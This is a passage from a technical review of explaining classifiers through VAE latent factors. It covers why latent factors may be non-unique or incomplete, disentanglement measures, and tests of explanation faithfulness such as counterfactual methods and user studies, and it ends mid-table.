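The evaluation mostly shows that the prototypes represent the data faithfully. Whether they also explain the classifier depends on the probabilities q_k(x), which come from a separate branch of the encoder and not from a measured distance to each prototype. Training for accuracy could lead this branch to assign an image to a prototype it does not resemble. The small differences between images and their matching prototypes suggest that this is uncommon, but they are averages, so they cannot rule it out for any single decision.

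### Whether the loss is inherent

The results so far do not establish that a readable classifier must be less accurate. Some of the loss depends on how the VAE is trained. With more data, the VAE of Patlatzoglou and colleagues used more factors and made smaller errors. Supervised training can also reduce the loss for linear models, as GdVAE's results on digits and faces suggest. Patlatzoglou and colleagues leave open whether the loss is unavoidable, but they expect complex representations to conflict with clinical interpretation. They suggest that where accuracy matters most, thorough testing of a model may be a better safeguard than explainability. They tested only three tasks, and the loss of accuracy could be different for a disease with one clear sign.

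High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier built on latent factors is readable. In the extreme case, a supervised encoder could compute the whole diagnosis internally and store the result in a single factor. A logistic regression on that factor would be as accurate as any black box and have only one weight to read. But traversing the factor would change everything that distinguishes sick from healthy patients at once, and the weight wouldn't show which of these changes mattered, because the complexity would have moved into the encoder. A fair test of a readable classifier therefore has to measure its accuracy and check whether each factor still stands for one recognisable property.

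### Explaining the replacement or the original

The weights of a classifier built on latent factors show how that classifier makes decisions, not how the black box it replaces made them. This is easy to overlook because the same regression can also be used to explain a black box. FactorECG's weights for the standard diagnoses are its decision rule. Sau and colleagues fitted their weights to their network's score, so those weights only approximate the network's decision rule.

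Similar accuracy does not make the two classifiers interchangeable. Two classifiers that are each right for 90 per cent of patients may disagree about as many as 20 per cent of them, if their mistakes fall on different people. They may also agree on every patient for different reasons. Van de Leur and colleagues suggest that the reliance on ST elevation may explain why another group's network for detecting a low ejection fraction had done worse in the general population. This is reasonable, but FactorECG's weights are not evidence for it, because the other network might not use ST elevation. Testing the hypothesis would mean running that network on ECGs with and without ST elevation.

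A hospital that adopts the new classifier gets explanations of the system that makes its predictions, but loses some accuracy. If it keeps the black box, the factors can only suggest what to test. Sau and colleagues also made a comparison that does not depend on the VAE, between the median waveform of the 1,000 ECGs with the highest scores and that of the 1,000 with the lowest. Liang and colleagues averaged 10,000 at each end. Such comparisons can show a feature of the heartbeat that the VAE leaves out, but they also include every other difference between high-scoring and low-scoring patients, whether or not the network uses it.

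## Why latent factors may be neither unique nor complete

A VAE can mislead an analyst by leaving out features. It can also mislead because a different set of latent factors may describe the same data equally well. Both problems come from the VAE's training objective, so more data would not remove them.

### Turning the axes

Suppose a VAE describes handwritten digits with two independent, standard normal factors, z_1 for the thickness of the strokes and z_2 for their slant. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

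u_1 = (z_1 + z_2) / √2 and u_2 = (z_2 − z_1) / √2.

These factors also have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent, so they match the prior exactly as well as z_1 and z_2 do. A second decoder can convert them back to z_1 and z_2 and then run the first decoder, so it generates the same digits with the same probabilities.

The two VAEs lead to different explanations of the same classifier. If the classifier's score is 3z_1, an analyst with the first VAE will conclude that it responds to thickness and ignores slant. In the second VAE's factors, the same score is 2.12u_1 − 2.12u_2. An analyst with the second VAE will see strokes become thicker and more slanted in one traversal and thinner and more slanted in the other, and will conclude that the classifier uses both factors equally. The second analyst's measurements are all correct. Raising u_1 by 1 adds 2.12 to the score, and a regression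 of the score on the factors fits perfectly with either VAE. The choice of axes changes only how the score is divided among the factors, but the summary consists of that division.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that normal distributions are not a special case. Take any prior with two or more independent, continuous factors. There are infinitely many one-to-one maps that mix the factors completely, so that changing any old factor changes every new one, and yet leave their joint distribution as it was. Such a map takes three steps to build:

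1. Replace each factor's value with the standard normal value at the same percentile.
2. Rotate the result by an angle that mixes every factor with every other.
3. Convert each coordinate back to the original distribution, again by matching percentiles.

Each rotation gives a different map, and a decoder that first undoes the map generates the same data. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish these models, so any factors it finds are entangled with those of some other model that fits equally well.

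Some later versions of the beta-VAE penalise the total correlation, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the factors and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This penalty doesn't distinguish u_1 and u_2 from z_1 and z_2, because both pairs have zero total correlation.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and models. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit through its inductive biases, the tendencies built into its design. One such bias in an ordinary VAE comes from its encoder, which describes each input by a cloud of codes whose axes line up with the factors. If the encoder can determine thickness much more precisely than slant, this cloud is a narrow upright ellipse. Turning the axes tilts the ellipse, and an encoder that can produce only upright ellipses fits it less well. Training therefore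 favors some axes over others, but this depends on how strongly each direction affects the pixels, not on the classifier. The effect disappears when two properties affect the pixels equally.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such biases work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of artificial images whose true factors, such as shape and size, were known. The models covered six methods, including the beta-VAE, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They then scored every model on six measures of disentanglement.

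On average, the method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, leaving 41 per cent to the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

A user without the true factors would need another way to recognise a good run. Reconstruction error, KL divergence and the evidence lower bound did not reliably predict the scores. Settings that worked well on one dataset helped little on another, where they matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3 per cent of trials when the measure stayed the same and in 54.9 per cent when the measure changed too.

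Most of the methods also failed to make the encoder's means uncorrelated. As the penalty grew, the correlations between factors fell in codes sampled from the encoder's distributions but generally rose in the means, which traversals and regressions normally use.

The experiments used simple images and a fixed range of settings, so the figures may not carry over to ECGs or X-rays. But nothing in the results suggests that real data would make the factors more stable. VAEs trained from different seeds may give different factors for the same ECG. Van de Leur and colleagues' argument that a single trained VAE always gives the same factors for the same ECG does not address this.

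### Extra information that fixes the axes

The theorem applies only to methods that learn from the data alone. Labels for the factors themselves or pairs of images known to share some factors can fix the axes. A classifier can also fix them, at least in part, as in the linear example from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) proved that an additional observed variable is enough if it changes the distribution of the factors in sufficiently varied ways.

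*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) uses the class labels for this purpose. Its system, CLAP, builds a classifier on latent factors. CLAP assumes that a patient's diseases affect "core" factors, such as the shapes of the heart and lungs, and that "style" factors, such as the type of scanner, are unrelated to the diseases. It also assumes that the core factors are independent and normally distributed among patients with the same label, and that a continuous one-to-one function turns all the factors into an image.

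The label fixes the axes if it changes the variances of the factors unequally. Suppose z_1 and z_2 both have variance 1 in healthy patients, but variances of 4 and 2 in sick ones. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new factors are still independent in healthy patients. In sick patients, each has variance 3 and their covariance is (2 − 4)/2 = −1, a correlation of −0.33. This violates the assumption of independence, so training rules out the rotation. If both variances had risen to 4, or if the disease had shifted only the means, the rotated factors would still satisfy the assumption.

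CLAP trains two VAEs with a shared decoder. The first encoder takes both the image and its label, which should fix the axes, but it can't classify new patients because it needs the label. The second encoder takes only the image and passes the core factors to a simple classifier. Because the decoder is shared, the second encoder has to use the same factors as the first. A penalty removes unnecessary factors, so the user doesn't need to know how many there are.

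Taeb and colleagues' theorem states that, with unlimited data and perfect training, CLAP recovers the true core factors up to their order and scale and predicts as well as possible. For the theorem to apply, the variance of every core factor must change between the same two label values, by a different ratio for each factor. The theorem also requires the best possible classifier to be one of the simple ones CLAP can use.

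The proof relies on the claim that any continuous one-to-one map that turns normal distributions into normal distributions is linear, which is false with two or more factors. For example, rotating each point of a standard normal distribution around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the distribution unchanged. With only two label values, this error undermines the result. In the example with variances of 4 and 2, a similar map can move points along the ellipses on which the ratio of the two class densities is constant. If the speed of this movement preserves the distribution of healthy patients, it also preserves that of sick patients, so the new factors satisfy every assumption but mix the true ones. More label values can rule this out, because one map would have to follow several families of ellipses at once. Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem required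 at least 2k label values for k normal factors, and Taeb and colleagues presented their lower requirement as an advantage.

The two requirements also conflict if the simple classifier is linear. When the variances of two normally distributed classes differ, the best log-odds include the square of each factor. A sum of one curve per factor would satisfy the theorem and still be readable, but Taeb and colleagues used linear classifiers in their experiments.

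The experiments by Taeb and colleagues are still encouraging. They created labels for three sets of artificial images from factors such as shape, size and colour. CLAP classified more than 99 per cent of the images correctly, and each of its traversals appeared to show one true factor. When they left out the VAE that sees the labels, the factors still predicted the classes, but several properties changed together in a single traversal. CLAP also recovered the factors less well when there was only one label.

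On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP was 90.3 per cent accurate, compared with 89.8 per cent for CCVAE, an earlier VAE. CLAP's traversals separated heart shape from lung shape, while CCVAE's mixed the two. The true factors are unknown for these images, and Taeb and colleagues chose CLAP's settings by looking at traversals of the training images. This favours settings whose traversals look separate, whether or not the factors are correct.

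The method is hard to apply to an existing classifier because replacing the labels with the classifier's decisions violates the assumption that the core factors are independent within each class. For example, if a classifier predicts disease whenever z_1 + z_2 is above 0, then among the patients it classifies as sick, those with a low z_1 must have a high z_2. Real labels can violate the assumption too. In the pneumonia example, sicker patients go to the hospital that prints the marker, so the marker and severity may be related even among patients with pneumonia.

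### Directions too small to keep

Even with the right axes, a VAE may leave out the property that the classifier uses. A linear model shows exactly when this happens.

Consider one direction in which the data vary, with mean 0 and variance v, independently of all other directions. The decoder multiplies a single factor z by w and assumes noise with a fixed variance s². For an input x, the encoder returns a normal distribution with mean ax and variance σ². Averaged over the data, the beta-VAE's loss in this direction is

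[ v(1 − aw)² + w²σ² ] / (2s²) + (β/2) · [ a²v + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ].

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the KL penalty. For a given w, the best encoder has a = w/(w² + βs²) and σ² = βs²/(w² + βs²). Substituting these values leaves

(β/2) · [ v/(w² + βs²) + ln( (w² + βs²)/(βs²) ) ].

The derivative with respect to w² is zero when w² + βs² = v, so the best decoder has w² = v − βs². A square cannot be negative, so if v is below βs², the best choice is w = 0. The VAE keeps the direction only if

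v > β · s².

Above this threshold, the factor carries ½ ln( v/(βs²) ) nats on average. Below it, encoding the factor would improve reconstruction too little to offset the penalty on the added information.

If data vary in two directions with variances 4 and 0.05, and s² = 0.1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.1, so the VAE keeps the first direction, encoding it with about 1.84 nats, and drops the second. If a classifier uses only the second direction, no latent factor represents what it uses. The classifier gives the same output for every reconstruction, and no traversal changes its decision.

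A VAE can lose the hospital's marker in the same way. Many VAEs add up the squared pixel differences, which amounts to s² = 0.5. If the marker brightens 20 pixels by 0.5 in half of the X-rays, its variance is 20 × 0.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for β = 1 but below the threshold of 2 for β = 4. A lesion of the same size and brightness that appears in only one X-ray in a hundred has a variance of about 0.05, so the VAE drops it for both values of β. Rare signs of disease are therefore especially likely to be missing. Deep VAEs do not follow this formula exactly, because their encoders can use more information for the few inputs that contain the lesion, but they face the same trade-off.

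### Posterior collapse and the number of factors

When w = 0, the factor is pure noise, which researchers call posterior collapse. Faulty training can cause it, but in the linear model it is the best solution. A factor may collapse because the data contain nothing more to describe, or because what remains is below the threshold. So counting the active factors doesn't show how many properties the data have, let alone how many a classifier uses.

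Adding latent factors helps only if there are fewer factors than directions above the threshold. In that case, a linear VAE keeps only the directions with the largest variances. Any factors beyond the number of directions above the threshold collapse. Recovering a direction below the threshold requires lowering β or s², or changing the loss, for example by adding a classifier-consistency loss.

The form of the decoder can also keep a property out of the latent code. In *Interpretable representation learning of quantum data enabled by probabilistic variational autoencoders*, de Schoulepnikoff, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues (2025) trained VAEs on simulated measurements of a chain of 20 quantum spins, each pointing up or down. In one phase of this system, the important pattern is how each spin relates to the one two places along, which the average direction of the spins doesn't show. A standard decoder,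 which uses the code to predict each spin independently, could not reproduce this pattern, so the phase did not appear in the latent code. The KL penalty did not cause this, since this VAE was trained without one. A decoder that also used the preceding spins to predict each spin reproduced the pattern with a single active factor. A standard decoder would probably have the same difficulty with a detector that recognises faked photographs by the grain of the camera's noise, because the grain is a relation between neighbouring pixels.

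An explanation whose latent axes are rotated can still contain all the evidence, and a better choice of axes would make it readable. But no choice of axes can restore missing evidence. When Patlatzoglou and colleagues gave an ECG network reconstructed beats, its performance dropped. This suggests that the reconstructions lacked some of the evidence, since rotating the axes would have left them unchanged.

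### Measuring disentanglement

Researchers who know the true factors can measure how closely the latent factors match them. A common set of measures is DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a model to predict each true factor k from the latent factors and records the importance R_jk of latent factor j, for example the size of its weight. The disentanglement of latent factor j is

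D_j = 1 − H(P_j) / ln K, with P_jk = R_jk / Σ_k R_jk,

where K is the number of true factors and H is entropy. D_j is 1 if the latent factor matters for only one true factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important latent factors. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction and asks whether a single latent factor captures each true one. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

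For the digits, z_1 and z_2 score 1 for disentanglement and completeness. After the rotation, u_1 and u_2 are equally important for both thickness and slant, so both scores fall to 0, while informativeness stays perfect. If a smaller rotation gave each variable importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two factors, disentanglement would be 0.53.

"Completeness" here does not mean that nothing is missing. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.05, the dropped direction hardly affects the disentanglement score, because no latent factor has any importance for that direction. Informativeness reveals the omission only if the analyst listed the direction as a true factor. An analyst who did not know about the hospital's marker would not have listed it.

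With real data, people have to choose the list of "true" factors themselves. Rossi (2025), in *Latent Space Interpretability for Autoencoders in Financial Crime Detection*, applied DCI to beta-VAEs trained on a year of bank transactions per account, using the yearly averages of the input features as the factors. With a small β, the codes kept detail but mixed the factors. Intermediate values separated them better, and large values made the latent space collapse. Rossi concludes that no setting is best for every purpose.

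The choice of disentanglement measure matters too. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, five of the six measures tended to agree, more closely on some datasets than on others, but the sixth, modularity, did not agree with them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures differ systematically in how they define disentanglement.

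Most importantly, the classifier plays no part in calculating these scores, so a VAE gets the same score whether the classifier relies on thickness, on slant or on something the VAE has dropped. One could adapt the completeness formula to measure how far the classifier's output depends on a single latent factor. A low value would still be ambiguous, because the classifier might combine several properties or use one property that the VAE has spread over several factors.

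## Tests of whether latent-factor explanations are faithful

Scores such as DCI are computed without the classifier. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires running the classifier, altering it, or comparing the explanation with something already known about the classifier. These approaches may disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

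Two of the three tests apply to explanations that single out part of an input. Sufficiency is the fall in the classifier's probability when only that part remains, and a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when only that part is removed, and a larger fall is better. Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in each lung and a hospital's marker. The classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 90 per cent if it finds the marker and at least one patch, 50 per cent if it finds a patch without the marker, and 10 per cent otherwise. One explanation names the left patch, and another names the marker. The left patch alone gives 50 per cent and the marker alone gives 10 per cent, so the left patch does better on sufficiency. Removing the left patch leaves the probability at 90 per cent, while removing the marker lowers it to 50 per cent, so the marker does better on comprehensiveness.

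Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so whoever applies it must decide what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. They analyse explanations that score or select input features, and suggest that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals. Latent factors raise the same questions, because an analyst has to choose how far to move a factor, which inputs to start from, and whether an average over inputs is good enough.

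### The reconstruction gap

The reconstruction gap shows whether the code still contains what the classifier uses. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the same kind of check for any generated example meant to keep its class. The analyst can count how often the class stays the same or measure how much the probabilities change. Patlatzoglou and colleagues applied the test to ECGs, and Gat and colleagues applied it to encoded activations.

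A large gap means that the code is missing something the classifier uses. A small gap is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, partly because averages hide rare cases. If a VAE erases a lesion that appears in one X-ray in a hundred, the classifier's accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, even though the explanation is useless for the patients with the lesion. Comparing outputs patient by patient would reveal this. The gap can also be small because either of two signs is enough for the classifier and the VAE has kept only one.

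A VAE trained with a classifier-consistency loss can pass the test in a worse way, by adding a faint pattern that restores the classifier's output without restoring the feature behind it. No version of the test evaluates individual factors, because rotating the axes of the latent space changes the factors but leaves every reconstruction the same.

### Changing a factor and running the classifier again

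Factor removal, AttFind and traversals whose images are fed to the classifier all test a factor by changing it and seeing whether the classifier's output changes. If it does, the classifier responds to something in the altered image. Attributing the response to the factor also requires knowing that the factor changed as intended and that nothing else relevant changed with it. Researchers can check the first condition by encoding the altered image again, but checking the second requires an independent measurement of the image's other properties, which VAE studies rarely have.

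For counterfactuals, this test often checks only that the class has changed, which *Unifying VXAI* calls prediction validity. Most searches stop when the class changes, so their results pass almost automatically.

An explanation can also pass the intervention test while omitting most of what the classifier relies on. If a classifier relies a little on cloudy lungs and heavily on a marker that the VAE omits, changing the cloudiness factor changes the output as expected, but no intervention on the code can reveal the marker. The reconstruction gap would show that something is missing, which is a good reason to report the two tests together.

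### Planting a feature

When researchers plant a feature in the training data so that it predicts the label, they know what a good explanation should identify. Gat and colleagues did this with classifiers trained on mostly female or mostly male smiles, and the xGEMs study did it with a biased hair-colour classifier.

A planted feature is a fair test of an explanation only if the classifier has learned to use it. The classifier may ignore the planted feature when the legitimate one is easier to learn. Researchers therefore have to check by adding the feature to real inputs, or removing it, and recording the classifier's response.

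A VAE trained on the same data will probably represent the planted feature even if the classifier ignores it, so an explanation might include the feature by mistake. Researchers can check for this by using the same VAE to explain a second classifier, trained on data in which the feature doesn't predict the label. A faithful method should report the feature only for the first classifier. The xGEMs study came close to this design, since it used one generative model for a biased and an ordinary classifier. But researchers tend to plant features that are easy to see, such as a coloured square, and a method that finds those could still miss a faint texture.

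### Randomising the classifier

One test of an explanation is to replace the classifier's weights with random numbers. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend on what the classifier had learned. Müller and colleagues' ranking of factors would fail this test because it is based on the dataset's labels, so changing the weights would not affect it. Latent shift passed, but it uses a plain autoencoder rather than a VAE. The VAE studies described earlier do not report this test.

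The classifier randomisation test would be simple to run on a VAE trained without the classifier. When the classifier takes part in training, each randomised classifier needs a new VAE, and VAEs also differ between random seeds. To pass the test, the explanations would then have to differ more between the trained and randomised classifiers than between two VAEs trained with the same classifier.

Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that an explanation depends somehow on the classifier's weights. Meaningless noise computed from the classifier's derivatives would also pass. A useful second test does the reverse, changing the classifier's internal calculation without changing any of its decisions. An explanation of how the classifier behaves should stay the same, but one of the best-known measures of faithfulness fails this test.

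### A distribution of inputs inside the classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues developed that measure for counterfactuals. In their example of turning a nine into a seven, they compared the direct pixel search and REVISE, the search with a VAE, with a third method that makes the classifier as certain as possible. The third method returned what looks like an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a classifier. The three images were very different, but the classifier gave each a very high probability of being a seven, so faithfulness needs its own definition.

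Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could be a draw from p(x|y′), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y′. They call it faithful if it could be a draw from p_θ(x|y′), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class.

A classifier returns the probability of a class given an input, not the probability of an input given a class. To get from one to the other, they use an idea from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). Just before its output, a classifier computes a score s_y(x), called a logit, for each class y. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

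p(y|x) = exp(s_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x)).

One can reuse the same logits to define a distribution over inputs:

p_θ(x|y) ∝ exp(s_y(x)).

On this reading, an image with a high logit for "seven" is a probable seven. To draw samples, one starts from a random image and repeatedly applies

x ← x + (ε²/2) · ∇s_y(x) + ε · r,

where ∇s_y is the derivative of the logit with respect to the image, ε is a small step size and r is random noise. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from such samples. Its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

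The same paper presents ECCCo, a search that aims for faithful counterfactuals without a VAE. It minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ_1 · d(x, x′) − λ_2 · s_y′(x′) + λ_3 · Ω(x′).

The first two terms are the usual classification loss and distance. The third rewards a high logit for the target class. The last, Ω, is based on conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to find which labels the classifier cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. Ω penalises inputs for which this set of labels is large.

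The results for ECCCo, REVISE and the direct search are below. Lower figures are better, and those for digits use a different distance measure from the others. The "generative" classifiers were trained both to classify inputs and to generate them.

| Data and classifier | Unfaithfulness: ECCCo | REVISE | Direct search | Implausibility: ECCCo | REVISE | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
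| House prices, ordinary | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.04 | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| House prices, generative | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Credit, ordinary | 3.84 | 4.09 | 4.10 | 2.13 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Digits, simple network | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.420 | 0.301 | 0.344 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.249 | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.335 |

For the ordinary house-price and credit classifiers, REVISE produced by far the most plausible counterfactuals but was hardly more faithful than the direct search. This fits the suspicion that its realism comes from the VAE. For the generative classifier of house prices, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo. Altmeyer and colleagues infer that faithfulness and plausibility go together when a classifier has learned what real inputs look like, and that a faithful counterfactual for any other classifier should look implausible.

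The evidence on images is much weaker. ECCCo's advantage over REVISE on digits is about 2 per cent for one network and zero for the other. The comparison itself also favours ECCCo, because its search and the sampling procedure both raise the same logit.

The measure's samples represent the distribution in the definition poorly. Altmeyer and colleagues follow common practice in using noise of 0.01 and multiplying the derivative by 1. With that much noise, the formula above would multiply the derivative by 0.01²/2, or 0.00005. The derivative therefore counts 20,000 times as much as it should, and the sampler mostly moves towards the inputs with the highest logits instead of drawing typical ones.

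Averaging distances causes the other problem. Suppose ten samples all lie at distance 1 from one another. An exact copy of one sample has an average distance of 0.9 from the ten, while their blurred mean has an average distance of 0.67. The mean therefore scores as more faithful, even though it resembles none of the samples.

### Whether the distribution means anything

Better sampling would not answer a more basic objection, which is that a classifier's predictions do not determine p_θ(x|y). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes no predictions, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it multiplies p_θ(x|y) by a factor proportional to exp(g(x)), which can change the distribution completely.

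Suppose a classifier's logits for an image are 2 for "seven" and 0 for "nine", so the probability of a seven is 88 per cent. If we add 5 to both logits whenever the image has a bright corner, they become 7 and 5, and the probability is still 88 per cent. The new classifier makes the same decisions as the old one, and the corner doesn't affect them. But its distribution makes images with a bright corner about 148 times as probable as before, relative to other images. Samples from this distribution will tend to have bright corners, and by Altmeyer and colleagues' measure a faithful counterfactual should have one too.

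The predictions do determine the ratio p_θ(x|seven) / p_θ(x|nine), since g cancels out. That ratio describes how the classifier tells sevens from nines, but not what either of them looks like. The arbitrariness is plain in the many detection models that return only one score, s. Writing the two logits as s and 0 makes every input equally probable in the second class, while writing them as s/2 and −s/2 does not, even though the predictions are identical.

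Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that ordinary training still produces a distribution that resembles the data, because the derivatives of logits usually look structured even though they could look like anything. They tested the link by training image classifiers with an extra term that pulls the implicit distribution towards that of the data. The derivatives became more structured and more informative, and pushing the distribution away from the data had the opposite effect. The accuracy of one classifier trained with the extra term fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent, though other settings did better.

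So the measure makes most sense for classifiers trained to generate inputs, where training fixes g. For an ordinary classifier, it describes something in the network's parameters that may not affect its decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that anyone who changes an input to test an explanation should record the change in probabilities or accuracy, because a change in a single logit may come from g. The same applies to tests of latent factors.

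### Counterfactuals in the classifier's own features

Mirror-CFE avoids the implicit distribution. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, argue that a classifier learns a set of features and the boundaries between classes in those features, and that a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. They therefore construct it in the classifier's last hidden layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. If z is the list of features for an image, and w·z + b is the difference between the logits of the target class and the original class, the counterfactual lies at

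z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b) · w / ‖w‖².

At k = 0.5 the point reaches the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of z on the other side. The log-odds are multiplied by 1 − 2k. If the classifier prefers four to nine with 90 per cent probability, k = 0.6 gives nine a probability of 61 per cent and k = 1 gives it 90 per cent. Adding the same weights to both classes doesn't move the boundary, because w is the difference between the two classes' weights.

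A separate generator turns the features into an image while the classifier stays frozen. When the loss only kept the image close to the original, the generator learned to add invisible noise. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced that loss with one that makes distances between images roughly proportional to distances between their features.

The main experiment tested whether each counterfactual still belonged to the target class after blurring, which destroys fine noise. On handwritten digits, practically all of Mirror-CFE's counterfactuals reached the target class, and 99 per cent were still in it after blurring. For two other methods with a trained generator, the share fell from 100 per cent to 79 per cent (C3LT) and 61 per cent (ExpGAN). REVISE reached the target class for only 2 per cent of the digits. This is strange for a search that stops when the class changes, so the comparison is weak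 evidence about VAEs.

An image can apparently pass the blurring test even when the change in it means nothing to a person. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the first image past the boundary as adversarial in most of their clothing examples and in their blood cell example, yet 99 per cent of such images passed the test on both datasets.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured faithfulness directly, by feeding the generated image back to the classifier. Its probability for the target class differed from the intended one by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average. They report this only for Mirror-CFE, because the other methods do not specify an intended probability. The result confirms that the image has the intended effect on the classifier, but the detail in the image may not come from the last layer. On larger photographs, the last layer alone gave blurred pictures, so they let the generator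 take detail from the original image's earlier layers and edit it.

### Criteria beyond changing the class

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, start from three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out for expert systems in 1993. They translate each into measurements on counterfactual images:

- Fidelity: the change is realistic and the classifier responds to it robustly. To test robustness, they train a copy of the classifier from a different random start and count how many of the counterfactuals also change the copy's decision.
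- Understandability: only a few meaningful properties change.
- Sufficiency: several counterfactuals for the same image show different reasons for the decision.

They also measure gain, the share of a classifier's errors that they eliminate by using the counterfactuals to repair it. A simulated expert with access to the true classes inspects the counterfactuals and proposes new training data. The researchers then retrain the classifier and test it on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

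Their main experiment compared their own method, SCE, with three others. All four use diffusion models. The classifiers had learned planted shortcuts, including a copyright tag on photographs of smiling people, the brightness of the background behind a square, and the hospital that supplied a tissue sample:

| Shortcut | Measure | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | Copy also changes its decision | 100% | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% |
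| Copyright tag | Gain | 69.6% | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Background | Copy also changes its decision | 96.1% | 100% | 28.4% | 36.7% |
| Background | Gain | 93.4% | 0% | 9.3% | −3.3% |
| Hospital | Copy also changes its decision | 100% | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% |
| Hospital | Gain | 22.0% | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% |

ACE's perfect score for the background means little, because ACE changed the decision for only 3.4 per cent of the images. The test with a copy also favours SCE, which searches using a smoothed copy of the classifier. More importantly, this test penalises any explanation that reveals a quirk of one particular network. An explanation of a hospital's classifier should show such a quirk even if a copy doesn't share it.

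Gain is more convincing because it depends on real images and on errors that the classifier makes. A method that never varies the copyright tag cannot be used to train the classifier to ignore it. But gain measures how useful a counterfactual is for repairing the classifier, so one that changes the tag along with three irrelevant properties could still score well. In the background experiment, removing the generative model from SCE reduced the gain from 93.4 to 32.8 per cent, so realistic changes seem to help identify what a classifier uses.

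In a follow-up, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) rank gain above the other criteria, which they call necessary but not sufficient because a meaningless change that affects both the classifier and its copy can score highly on them. Their system, DiDAE, changes one component at a time in the features of a pretrained image model and uses a diffusion decoder to turn the result into an image. They count a "verified flip" only if the real classifier changes its decision on that image and re-encoding the image shows that the intended component moved in the intended direction.

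They applied this to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The most active component in these images represented trains in general and gave no information about the decision. Ranking by verified flips instead identified a component labelled "tracks", with 40 flips. The pictures showed that this label was misleading, because the component represents a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the image. Repairing the classifier along this component raised its average accuracy across groups of images from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

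A VAE could use the same check, with its own encoder in the second step. However, a component would pass even if it moved only slightly or other components moved too. DiDAE's test with a planted shortcut, a fireboat's jet of water, is also easy, because the researchers selected the training images using the water-jet component itself. The shortcut was therefore certain to match something the system could represent.

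### Asking people what the classifier does

An explanation should teach people something about the classifier, and researchers can test this by asking them to predict its output or diagnose its faults. But people may do well for the wrong reasons. If a classifier is right 98 per cent of the time, a participant can predict its output by looking at the input and ignoring the explanation. In the pneumonia example, someone who believed the false explanation about cloudy lungs would predict the classifier's output well on X-rays from the same two hospitals. The questions therefore have to include cases in which the explanation and the obvious guess disagree.

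Such tests of generative explanations have had mixed results. CLUE, which uses a VAE, helped people predict when a classifier would be uncertain, while latent shift hardly helped radiologists spot a classifier's mistakes. The StylEx study tested only whether people could recognise an attribute. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that this task is too simple to measure what users have learned about the model.

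The researchers built a dataset of abstract animals, each made of eight blocks, with two classes called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has a pair of legs that points inwards, and in Stretchy that pair points outwards. The researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with the class. Because a program draws the animals, the researchers could change one property, keep the others fixed and run the classifier again to measure directly which properties it uses.

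The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network rather than a VAE. It converts an image into features, classifies the image with a weighted sum of those features, and can convert any features back into an image exactly. Moving the features along the classifier's weights therefore produces a counterfactual with no reconstruction gap. A second group of participants saw "concepts", which are highlighted regions that correspond to the network's internal features. A third group saw a baseline with no explanation method, a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score.

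Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. They judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. In the table, R² is the share of the change in the classifier's score that a straight-line relation with the property explains:

| Property | Decisions changed by altering it | R² | Correct with baseline | Correct with counterfactuals |
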